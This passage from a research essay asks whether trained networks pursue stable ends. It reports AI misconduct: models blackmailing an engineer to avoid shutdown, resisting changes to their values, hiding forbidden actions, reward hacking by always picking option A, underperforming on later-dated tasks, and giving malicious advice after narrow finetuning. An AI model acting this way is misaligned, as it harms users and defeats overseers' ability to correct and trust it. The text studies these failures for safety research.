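Further training can also change a model's conduct in areas unrelated to the new examples. Betley and colleagues discovered that GPT-4o became malicious after training on 6,000 coding requests with insecure answers, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the result and extended it to other subjects in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and several other topics. When a user asked the model trained on wrong car maintenance answers for ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct answers about the same topics had no such effect. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused the problem, even though a reward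 is only a number and contains no examples of malice.

Wang and colleagues looked for what had changed using a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks the first one's activity into many separate features. They compared these features before and after the bad training, and narrowed 2.1 million of them down to the ten that most strongly controlled the misalignment. The feature with the strongest effect corresponds to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the retrained models.

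The persona was probably there before the bad training. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) looked for the origin of similar features in four models with public weights by searching a million web documents from a pretraining collection for matching text. The search repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's activity before the narrow training could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

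These findings fit the persona selection model, since the new training apparently made the network more likely to use a character it could already play. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* helps explain why the change spreads. Models can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but the general solution is more stable and efficient, so training apparently produces a generally bad character more easily than a good one with a single exception.

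Researchers still disagree about the explanation. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) notes that rival accounts emphasize the intentions that the training examples imply, or features of the training process, and that each rests on different models and data. It also reports that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways, so the overall rate may not show what kind of end, if any, has changed.

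It is also unclear how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 models with public weights. Larger models were more susceptible, and stopping the training earlier often prevented the problem. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the results can depend on superficial details such as the length of the training answers. Length largely explained why a few good examples had seemed to repair a misaligned model almost at once. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again.

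Repair often takes little data too. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to bring measured misalignment back to zero after training on insecure code. The malicious tendency may still have remained, however. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues in which three common remedies reduced misalignment, but some of it reappeared in response to particular triggers, including harmless prompts.

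Together with the experiments on elasticity, these results suggest that the repertoire a language model acquires in pretraining is its most durable feature. The character it normally plays, and therefore the ends it normally pursues, is much easier to change. Models vary too much in susceptibility to say that a small amount of training will always change the character, but having a stored program clearly doesn't prevent this.

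### Are coherent preferences stable?

Some evidence seems to point the other way. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, argues that language models have coherent value systems that go beyond repeating the biases in their training text. If a model with coherent preferences prefers A to B and B to C, it should also prefer A to C. If its preferences are consistent enough, a researcher can give each outcome a number, its *utility*, so that the model tends to choose the outcome with the higher number. Mazeika and colleagues also examined whether models value uncertain outcomes in line with these utilities. If A has a utility of 10 and C has a utility of 0, an even chance of A or C should have a utility of 5.

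Other studies have found less consistency. Saebo and colleagues summarize several as showing that leading models seem to share core values but adhere to them inconsistently across contexts. Wording also affects what models do over a whole run. In the investment simulation, GPT-5-mini struggled to return to the right goal after taking over from a drifting model, but did so consistently once the prompt stated that the budget it had to use included the stocks it already held. The model may simply have misunderstood the first prompt, so a change in behaviour after rewording doesn't always mean a preference has changed.

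The two sets of findings are compatible, since a model can rank outcomes consistently when questions follow a standard format and rank them differently when the format changes. More importantly, a model's preferences can be coherent at any one time and still change over time. Training that replaced a helpful character with a malicious one could leave the model just as coherent as before. To show that preferences are stable, researchers would have to measure them, train the model on something unrelated, and measure them again.

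### Who can rewrite the program?

Experiences such as imprinting change a gosling's brain but do not normally rewrite its inherited program. Developers can alter a network's weights in hours, and a few thousand training examples, or even a few hundred, may be enough to change its behavior across many subjects.

Retraining a network is more like breeding animals than teaching one. Breeders change inherited programs, but only from one generation to the next. An organism's program is stable within its lifetime partly because selection cannot revise an animal that is already alive. Gradient descent, however, can revise the same network as often as its owner likes. If the owner never retrains it, its program may be as fixed as an animal's, but that depends on the owner's decision, not on anything in the weights.

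A network's own ends could make its goals more stable in one way. As Arike and colleagues note, Greenblatt and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models sometimes try to prevent changes to their values, even when no prompt has told them to. If a model succeeded, its ends would be more stable than its owner intended. That stability would come from the model's particular ends and its ability to protect them, not from its being teleonomic, because a program can direct a process toward a goal without containing anything that defends the goal against change.

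## Would it withstand disturbance and damage?

Even if nobody retrains a network, something can disturb it while it runs, or part of it can fail. Accounts of goal-directedness differ on whether a goal-directed process has to cope with such trouble. Ernest Nagel made coping the defining feature, while Mayr treated it as an aid to precision.

### Persistence and plasticity

Nagel's example was the water content of human blood, which stays close to 90%. Bedau explains in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that the kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it. When someone sweats heavily, the kidneys remove less and the muscles release more, and when someone drinks, the reverse happens.

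For Nagel, a goal-directed system has two important properties. *Persistence* means that it adjusts to disturbances that would otherwise keep it from the goal. *Plasticity* means that it can reach the goal by different routes or from different starting points. An observer can check for both, within limits, without knowing what is inside the system.

A marble in a bowl also has both properties, since it rolls back to the bottom from any side. Nagel tried to exclude it by also requiring that the variables controlling the system be able to vary independently, a condition Okasha finds somewhat obscure. Bedau shows how hard it is to make this work, because a pendulum can meet the condition without having a goal. If it hangs from a rubber band that stretches with the temperature, two independent variables control it. If its bob is steel and there is a magnet underneath, two independent forces bring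 it back to rest.

Nagel later required that a goal-directed system's own structure, and not only the laws of nature, keep disturbance and correction in balance. A steam engine with a speed governor qualifies, because the balance disappears when someone disconnects the governor. But a marble in a bowl also qualifies, because the marble stops returning to the center when someone shatters the bowl. Bedau concludes that the whole approach fails because it tries to define goals without reference to value.

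Mayr objected to similar definitions because they would make a river teleological for flowing into the ocean. He thought the program that starts and directs the process is what matters. He expected programs to cope with disturbances, since a developing embryo is always at risk of going off course. But he did not make this part of the definition, so a warbler that a storm blows out to sea would still count as migrating.

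A network that could withstand no disturbance would not be goal-directed on Nagel's account. A fragile network could still meet all of Mayr's criteria for a program, so its robustness has to be tested separately by experiment.

The experiments concern both disturbances to a program's execution and damage to the program itself. A storm disturbs a warbler's flight without changing its genes, whereas a mutation changes the program. For a network, an unexpected error message is a disturbance, and deleting some of the weights is damage.

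### Disturbing a run

The Sokoban agent could replace a blocked route, and the language agent coped with a swapped start and goal, so both meet Nagel's conditions fairly well. Agents recover from mistakes less consistently, as the vending-machine and investment simulations showed.

An agent on a long task must be able to recover from mistakes, because even rare ones add up. If an agent makes a serious mistake on 1% of its steps and never corrects any, it has a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without one, but only about 1 chance in 23,000 of getting through 1,000. If it notices and corrects 99% of its mistakes, it has about a 90% chance of finishing 1,000 steps with every mistake corrected. The agents that built browser games nearly always stayed on task over about a thousand calls to the model, so either their serious mistakes were extremely rare or they corrected most of them. Correction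 probably played a large part, since an agent that runs its unfinished program can see when the program crashes.

A network gets no such feedback from outside during a single pass. It can tolerate a lot of random noise, yet a small change chosen by someone who knows its weights can alter its output a great deal and make it fail. Suppose one unit has 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and every input changes by 0.01. If the changes go up or down at random, their effects mostly cancel and the weighted sum typically moves by about 0.1. If someone raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers the rest, the effects add up and the sum moves by 10. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues gave an explanation of this kind for *adversarial examples*, such as pictures that a network misclassifies after changes too slight for a person to notice.

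A small difference can also grow during a language model's run. If the model gives "left" a probability of 0.41 and "right" 0.40, an extra space in the prompt might reverse their order. The chosen word then becomes part of the input for every later step, so two runs that began almost identically can soon have little in common. They may still reach the same result if later feedback reveals the mistake, so a run can be robust even though its individual passes are fragile.

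### Removing and rounding weights

Engineers often damage networks on purpose to make them cheaper to run. One method, *pruning*, sets some of the weights to zero. *SparseGPT* (2023) showed that developers could remove at least half of a large language model's weights without retraining it and lose little accuracy. The paper's method removed 50% to 60% of the weights in two models with about 175 billion weights each.

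Researchers usually measure the harm by *perplexity*, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 6 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely pieces. *AutoAssumption* (2026) compares a dozen ways of choosing which half of the weights to remove. The table gives the perplexity of two models when intact, after removal by the best of these methods, and after removal by the simplest, which removes the smallest weights.

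| | Intact | Best method | Smallest weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 5.68 | 6.78 | 17.26 |
| LLaMA-30B | 4.10 | 4.93 | 7.55 |

With the best method, perplexity rose by about a fifth in both models, so the larger model was no more tolerant. The simplest method did far more harm, especially to the smaller model. The good results therefore depend on choosing carefully which weights to remove, and some methods also adjust the remaining weights to compensate. Unlike accidental damage, this removal is deliberate, and part of the robustness comes from the method used.

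There is also a limit to how many weights even careful methods can remove. *The Sparsity Whisperer* (2026) reports that when the share of weights removed from Llama 2 7B rose from 50% to 65%, perplexity rose from 6.25 to 18.23 with one method and from 5.88 to 8.24 with a slower one.

The other common method is *quantization*, which stores each weight less precisely. With 4 bits per weight, for example, every weight in a group takes one of 16 values. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) found that this lowered Qwen3-30B's scores by less than 4 percentage points on most reasoning tasks. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, had a much larger drop on a set of competition mathematics problems, and 3-bit weights lowered scores further. Scores on general tests usually changed little even when reasoning scores clearly declined.

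This difference matters for goal-directed behaviour because a model could predict text almost as well and still be worse at carrying out a long task. *ReQAT* (2026) found that models quantized after training did substantially worse when their responses were long, as expected if small errors accumulate. Training a model to work with reduced precision lessened the problem. None of these studies tested whether a damaged agent kept pursuing the same end, so they are only indirect evidence about the robustness of goals.

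### Do networks repair themselves?

While pruning methods look for weights that a network can do without, researchers who study how networks work often remove a part that seems important. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) did this with a language model of 7 billion weights. They used 1,209 prompts that asked for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played professionally, and disabled one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts.

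Later layers often made up for much of the loss. In one example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer after the researchers disabled layer 18. Some late MLP layers normally reduce support for the most likely answer, and they reduced it less when that support fell. In the middle of the network, where the effect was strongest, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost support.

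Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that self-repair is much less orderly than a body's healing. They disabled individual attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, and tested several models on ordinary text. On average, the models compensated only partly for the missing head, and the amount varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes a model overcorrected and did better without the head.

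Some of this "repair" is a side effect of how transformers rescale their activity to a standard size before producing an output. Suppose the activity is (3, 4), which has length 5. Rescaling it to length 1 turns the second number into 0.8. Deleting the 3 reduces the length to 4, so the second number becomes 1 after rescaling. That is a quarter larger, although nothing in the network responded to the damage. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling accounts for up to about 30% of self-repair on average.

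They also found neurons that partly cancel what earlier parts of the network add. If a head adds 1 to the score of a word and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of standing opposition is the general explanation. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the total effect on the answer. Instead of simply deleting this signal, they varied its strength λ from 1 (intact) through 0 (removed) to −1 (reversed), and measured how much other parts of the network contributed to the right answer. Most followed a straight line:

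contribution = own part + γ × λ

If a neuron's own part is 0.5 and γ is −1.5, it contributes −1 in the intact network and 0.5 when the signal is gone. A true backup would stay at its resting level until the signal fell far enough, and tests at intermediate signal strengths showed no such threshold. Comparing only the two extremes could make it look as if the neuron had switched on to replace the missing signal. Of the 81 parts tested, 68 followed the line, and 52 of those had a negative γ. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation checked.

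If this account is right, self-repair occurs because a neuron that opposes the right answer opposes it less after damage, rather than because a backup component takes over. This still reduces the effect of damage, so it gives the network some of the persistence Nagel describes. But the neuron also reduces support for the right answer when nothing is damaged, and it does not measure how far the answer is from being correct.

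Rushing and Nanda suggest another possibility that is closer to plasticity. Each layer might refine a draft answer from earlier layers, so that a job left undone by one head triggers a later head to do it. As evidence, they cite "backup" heads in the small model GPT-2 that begin copying a name when they receive the activity that the primary heads normally read. However, other kinds of head do not seem to have a replacement.

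Backups are easy to miss, because removing one while the primary heads are working may do little. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked GPT-2's heads by their apparent importance in the intact network, a known backup outranked a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time. When it ranked them by how much their importance grew after the primary heads were removed, the figure was 94%. But models may not always have backups. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuits that four models used to tell living things from lifeless ones, and the same search found no compact replacement, though a more diffuse one could still exist.

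### One weight that ruins a model

A network that can lose half its weights and still work may stop working if it loses one particular weight. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set a single weight in Llama-7B to zero. The model then wrote gibberish, its average accuracy on a set of tests fell from 70.11% to 35.14%, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211. When they kept that weight and removed 7,000 other large ones, accuracy was still 69.22%.

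This "super weight" is in an early layer, where it helps to produce one extremely large number that later layers carry forward unchanged whatever the prompt. The weight lowers the probability of very common words. Given the text "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the most probable next word was "the", at 9.0%. Restoring the large number by hand brought average accuracy back to only about 50%, so the weight must also have other effects. Most of the models Yu and colleagues examined had no more than three such weights, and none had more than six.

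Later work confirmed the result in some models, but it is unclear how general it is. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, removed the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed for five models, and all five collapsed. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024. They saw no effect when they removed weights from five other models, and concluded that the phenomenon is not universal. But they chose those weights by size alone, and Yu and colleagues had already shown that most large weights are dispensable, so these models may have super weights that the search missed.

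A company blog post, Wesel's *Language models are getting harder to kill* (2025), gives better evidence that some networks lack critical weights. Wesel searched four mixture-of-experts models using a version of Yu and colleagues' method. Three could still write coherent text without any of the candidate weights, but Qwen3 could not. Its critical weights were in the same few groups of neurons that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) had found to be indispensable. Wesel suggests that training normally prevents such dependence in these models by penalizing them for sending too much text to any one group, and that Qwen3's version of the penalty allows more specialization. Nobody has tested this by training otherwise identical models with and without the penalty.

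### Does robustness have the same cause in organisms?

Organisms also have both spare and indispensable parts. In 2002, an international consortium reported deleting nearly all of the roughly 6,000 genes in baker's yeast, one gene per strain. About 19% of the genes were essential, meaning that yeast could not grow without them even in a rich medium. Yeast could survive losing any one of the others, but losing certain pairs is fatal, much as a network may fail only when it loses both a primary head and its backup. When researchers later grew the surviving strains under a wide range of stresses, nearly every deletion slowed growth under at least one of them. Quantized models can similarly do well on general tests and badly on hard reasoning.

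Yeast shows that a system produced by natural selection can be robust and still have fatal weak points, so a super weight is no reason to deny that a network runs a program. The share of essential genes is not directly comparable with the share of weights that engineers can remove, because a gene does far more than a typical weight.

Development is robust in another way, which Conrad Waddington called *canalization*. It tends to reach the usual outcome despite disturbance. He pictured a ball rolling along a deep valley, whose walls steer it back when something knocks it sideways. Mayr agreed that such corrective mechanisms are common and important. Natural selection is an obvious explanation for them, since an embryo that developed abnormally whenever the weather turned cold would leave no offspring. It is less clear that selection directly favoured tolerance of missing genes, because any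 particular gene rarely fails. Every embryo experiences changes in temperature and nutrition, and tolerance of missing genes may be partly a by-product of the mechanisms that cope with those changes.

Training sometimes exposes networks to the damage they withstand. In *dropout*, for example, engineers switch off random parts of a network during training, so it has to learn not to depend too much on any one of them. Researchers had suspected that dropout caused self-repair, but McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without it. They conjecture that gradient descent itself may occasionally break parts of a network, in which case training would favour networks with backups. This cause would be much like the one behind canalization.

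Most of the other evidence suggests that robustness is a by-product of training. Rescaling and standing opposition soften the effect of damage, but there is no sign that training favoured them for doing so. Tolerance of reduced precision also depends on incidental features of training. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) found that quantization did more harm as engineers lowered the learning rate toward the end of training. Small models trained on very different amounts of text had similar errors once the learning rate had come down. These training runs did not reward models for working well at low precision.

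An agent's ability to recover during a run more plausibly has a cause like canalization. Selection favours embryos that develop normally in the cold, and reinforcement learning on long tasks can similarly favour attempts that recover from mistakes, because they tend to score better. This is a reason to expect agents to cope with the kinds of trouble they met in training, but they may still fail when a layer is removed or an input is designed to mislead them.

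## Would it pursue the same end in new situations?

A robust agent may recover from every setback and still reach the wrong end, because behavior that used to achieve the right one may not do so in an unfamiliar environment. This happens to organisms too, although selection has worked on their programs for far longer than any training run lasts.

### Following the light

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright described freshwater plankton that move up and down each day. He thought the goal of this behaviour was to keep the light around them roughly constant, which a researcher could check with artificial lights. He thought its function was to keep their oxygen supply constant, since oxygen normally varies with sunlight. The goal of a behaviour and the benefit it brings could therefore differ.

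Okasha accepts this conclusion but corrects the biology. Light is the main cue the plankton follow, but the benefit is probably something else that varies with light, such as avoiding predators. Okasha also limits the conclusion to cases where the goal and the benefit merely occur together. If reaching the goal *causes* the benefit, selection also favoured reaching the goal, and the goal itself can count as the function.

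Two things that merely occur together can separate when conditions change. A lamp at the bottom of a lake would presumably drive the plankton up toward the surface, regardless of any predators there.

Hatchling sea turtles usually leave the nest at night and crawl toward the brightest part of the horizon, which on an undeveloped beach is normally over the sea. Near hotels and roads, the brightest part may be inland, and hatchlings that crawl toward the lights often die of exhaustion or are run over. Biologists call this an *evolutionary mismatch*, in which a trait that selection favoured under past conditions does harm under new ones.

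The lost hatchling's program has not malfunctioned. It existed before the crawl and directs it, and selection shaped it because reaching the sea helped turtles survive. By Mayr's criterion, crawling toward a hotel is therefore as teleonomic as crawling toward the water. Whether the hatchling is still pursuing the same end depends on whether that end is the sea or the bright horizon. On a dark beach, both lie in the same direction, so nobody could tell which one it was pursuing by watching it.

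### Running past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) separated two ends in this way in neural networks. One agent played CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. The agent trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels with different layouts, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place.

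The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the hazards on the way. This is called *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different end from the one its designers intended. An agent that got stuck or fell into the lava would have lost its skills instead.

The share of coins collected is a misleading measure because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. It did not seek out the coin, and kept going to the right after passing it.

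It is harder to say what the agent was pursuing instead. The training method that Langosco and colleagues used produces both a policy and a "critic", which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and the coin's presence didn't noticeably change them. The researchers made the wall permeable to test whether the policy was also aiming for it. If it was, the agent should have stopped there, but all 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The policy and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin from the same rewards.

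An agent that only moves right has a direction but perhaps no end point. Some migrating birds are similar. In the 1950s, the ornithologist Albert Perdeck caught thousands of starlings migrating through the Netherlands and released them in Switzerland. The adults corrected their course toward their usual wintering area, but most of the young birds kept to their usual direction and ended up in southern France and Spain. Migration is one of Mayr's standard examples of teleonomic behavior, so it would be odd to deny that a program is teleonomic because it specifies only a direction.

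Langosco and colleagues also tested whether a formal measure of goal-directedness can detect this kind of failure. They wrote out paths across a 20-by-20 grid and compared two explanations for each path, that an agent was heading for a particular square or that a device was reacting in fixed ways to whatever was in front of it. For paths that led to the goal's old position, the average log probability was 15.9 higher under the first explanation, a factor of about 8 million. The measure gave these paths a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, the same as for paths that led to the goal's new position. Paths that imitated a loss of skill got 0.07. The measure therefore distinguished pursuit of a goal from incompetence, but didn't show whether the goal was the intended one.

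### Why a substitute can win

Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent is more likely to pursue a substitute for the intended end if the substitute is easier to learn, perhaps because it depends on simpler features or because the agent achieves it more often. They compare this with humans, who tend to care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible.

In another of their games, an agent earned points only by opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying. Collecting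 keys had helped cause success in training, whereas reaching the end of a CoinRun level had only accompanied it. On Okasha's reasoning, collecting keys was therefore a function as well as a goal, but it still didn't help the agent once there were more keys than it could use.

When two ends earn exactly the same reward, the reward cannot favour either one. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse what happens then in a simplified system that switches between fixed policies. Each policy has a score, and its share of the system's behaviour is proportional to the exponential of that score. Training changes the scores by this rule:

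change in score = share × (reward − average reward)

Suppose an agent runs right 50% of the time, goes for the coin 30% of the time and wanders the other 20%. The first two policies always earn 1 point and wandering earns nothing, so the average reward is 0.8. One training step of size 1 changes the scores by 0.10, 0.06 and −0.16, which makes the shares about 53.1%, 30.6% and 16.4%. Running right now has a larger lead over going for the coin, although both earn the same reward. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that such a lead always grows in this system. Training removes the wandering, but the agent's initial habits determine which successful policy it uses most.

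Moving the coin in some training levels makes going for the coin earn more than running right. If the coin is in a random place in 2% of levels, and an agent that runs right hits it by accident in half of those, running right earns an average of 0.99 points and going for the coin earns 1. The difference is small, but training can act on it many times. Langosco and colleagues found that randomizing the coin's position in 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and that randomizing more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could cope with a coin anywhere in the level.

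Variation does not always work so well. In the maze game with the cheese, Langosco and colleagues found that agents kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large region in training. Designers also have to know what to vary. Another agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line, and its training never required it to distinguish the line's colour from its shape. When the researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to look for the colour and not the shape.

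*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines minimax regret as a way to select training levels automatically. The method favours levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. If the agent ignored the coin, these would include levels where the coin had been moved. The method can select such levels only if the available set includes some where the two ends require different behaviour.

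### Always choosing option A

Language models can make the same kind of mistake. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained several models by reinforcement learning on 1,266 multiple-choice mathematics problems in which the correct answer was always option A. The training never rewarded a wrong answer, but a model could earn full reward either by solving the problems or by always choosing A.

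When the researchers then shuffled the options, Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The model chose A 94% of the time. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, but size alone did not determine which models were susceptible.

Some models still worked out the correct number in their written reasoning but then chose A. Qwen2.5-3B did this in 19% of answers according to a check that compared numbers, and in 66% according to a language model that judged the reasoning. The true rate is therefore uncertain, but both figures were close to zero or low when the same model had trained on shuffled options.

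The habit also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions about topics such as biology and management, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time, compared with 27% after training on shuffled options. Given a choice between a harmful act and honest work, it chose the harmful act in 84% of samples when that was option A, and never when it was option B. This test used a single prompt, but swapping the options shows that the model was choosing by letter and had no preference for harm. A further 200 steps of training on shuffled options removed the habit in some models, but two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A on about 84% of the questions from other subjects.

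In a more extreme case, Barzdukas and colleagues first trained a small model to answer sometimes as "Alice" and sometimes as "Bob". Alice answered questions labelled "Distribution: A" correctly and refused those labelled "Distribution: B", while Bob did the reverse. They then used reinforcement learning only on questions labelled "Distribution: A". Accuracy on those rose from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on the same questions labelled "Distribution: B" fell from 40% to zero, because the model now almost always answered as Alice.

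The researchers put the two characters there deliberately, and say that natural failures may look quite different. Still, the experiment shows that a model can improve steadily in training while getting worse at the same task in another setting. In another version, training on tasks labelled 2025 left the model underperforming on tasks labelled 2026 and 2027. Any model used after training will also be given later dates, but there is no evidence that ordinary training makes models underperform in response.

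### Do trained values carry over?

Developers want a model's values to carry over to situations they didn't anticipate. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent can serve its goal by doing something unethical. In one, the agent can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over three kinds of dilemma.

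The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in very similar situations, which only reduced its rate of misbehavior to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the examples also included the ethical reasons for refusing, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much text of this kind.

They then trained the model on conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. These were much less like the test, since the model didn't have to act and had nothing at stake. But 3 million tokens (pieces of text) of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the test-like examples, and the resulting model also did better on a separate, broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When Claude didn't rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, the misbehaviour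 rate was 19%.

Training on cases like the test can therefore produce a good score without changing the model's behavior much elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such cases, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem was a gap in training. Most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, whereas the dilemmas involved an agent using tools. There, the model apparently drew on what it had learned in pretraining about AI characters in dramatic stories. It misbehaved more when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation. Adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations also helped, even though the tools were of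 no use there. Like placing the coin randomly, this varied an irrelevant feature of the training situation.

In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of the constitutional documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. These results are encouraging, but they come from one company's models and a limited set of tests. Kutasov and colleagues also don't fully understand why some methods carry over to new situations better than others.

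Seven months later, Lindsey was less optimistic in the priorities update from Anthropic's interpretability team, writing that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reported that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. Both accounts can be true, because a method can generalize better than earlier ones and still fail in many situations.

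A model's end is also becoming harder to learn from its written reasoning. According to Lindsey, newer models can solve more problems without writing out their thinking. Even when the reasoning is written out, it can be a poor guide, as it was for the models that calculated the right answer and then chose A.

### Competence and world models

Two theorems might seem to offer firmer grounds for prediction. According to both, if an agent does well in many situations, its policy must contain a *world model*, meaning enough information to predict how its environment behaves.

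Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that copes with many changes to its environment. They show that someone who knows what the agent would do after each change can work out which things in the environment cause which. For example, suppose an agent decides each morning whether to take an umbrella. Carrying it costs 0.3 points and getting wet costs 1 point, so the agent should take it if the chance of rain is above 30%. We tell the agent that a machine will force it to rain with probability p, and that otherwise the weather will be normal. If the agent starts to take the umbrella when p passes 0.125, the normal chance of rain, q, must satisfy

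0.125 + 0.875 × q = 0.3

so q is 0.2. The agent's choices have revealed a fact about the weather.

The calculation works only because we already knew what the agent wanted. If carrying the umbrella cost 0.4 points, the same choices would imply a normal chance of rain of about 0.31. The theorem likewise takes the agent's objective, or *utility function*, as given. It also assumes that:

- the agent knows what has changed
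- it does well after every change of a very broad class, which includes changes to any relevant part of the environment
- its decision does not affect the environment
- the best decision depends on what the environment is like

If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the model recovered from its choices is slightly inaccurate. Richens and Everitt expect they could drop the third assumption, but they exclude changes to the objective itself.

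Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, instead vary the goal and keep the environment the same. Their agent receives a goal, such as reaching one state and then another, and its actions can affect what happens next. The environment has a finite number of states, its rules never change, the agent can see all of it, and every state is reachable from every other. By offering the agent goals that it can meet in either of two ways and seeing which way it chooses, the researchers can estimate the probability P that an action leads to a particular state. The error is at most

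√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the largest number of steps in the goals, and δ is the proportion by which the agent's success rate may fall short of the best possible. If P is 0.5 and n is 51, the error is at most 0.1 for a perfect agent and about 0.14 for one that succeeds half as often as it could. An agent that only pursues immediate results need not contain a world model.

Real agents are good at some tasks and bad at others, so the assumption of general competence is demanding. In a small simulation, Richens and colleagues still recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that failed completely at some goals. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) replaces the requirement of uniform competence with guarantees about single transitions between states. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that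 see only part of their environment.

None of this shows which end a network will pursue. Richens and colleagues point out that one can calculate a policy from a goal and a world model, or infer a goal from a policy and a world model. Their own theorem shows how to infer the world model from the policy and the goal, so the goal must already be known. Richens and Everitt also show that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions for *any* objective in the same environment. An agent whose goal is the coin and one whose goal is the right-hand wall could have identical models of a CoinRun level.

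An agent that is competent in enough new situations must at least be pursuing the intended end in those situations, but the theorems assume this competence rather than prove it. The original CoinRun agent was not competent at collecting moved coins, so a theorem about agents that are competent at it does not apply to that agent.

### The same end or a correlated one?

Knowing that a program is teleonomic is not enough to expect it to pursue the same end in new situations. A sea turtle hatchling's program is teleonomic on both dark and lit beaches, and a CoinRun agent could satisfy Mayr's definition whether it went for the coin or kept running right.

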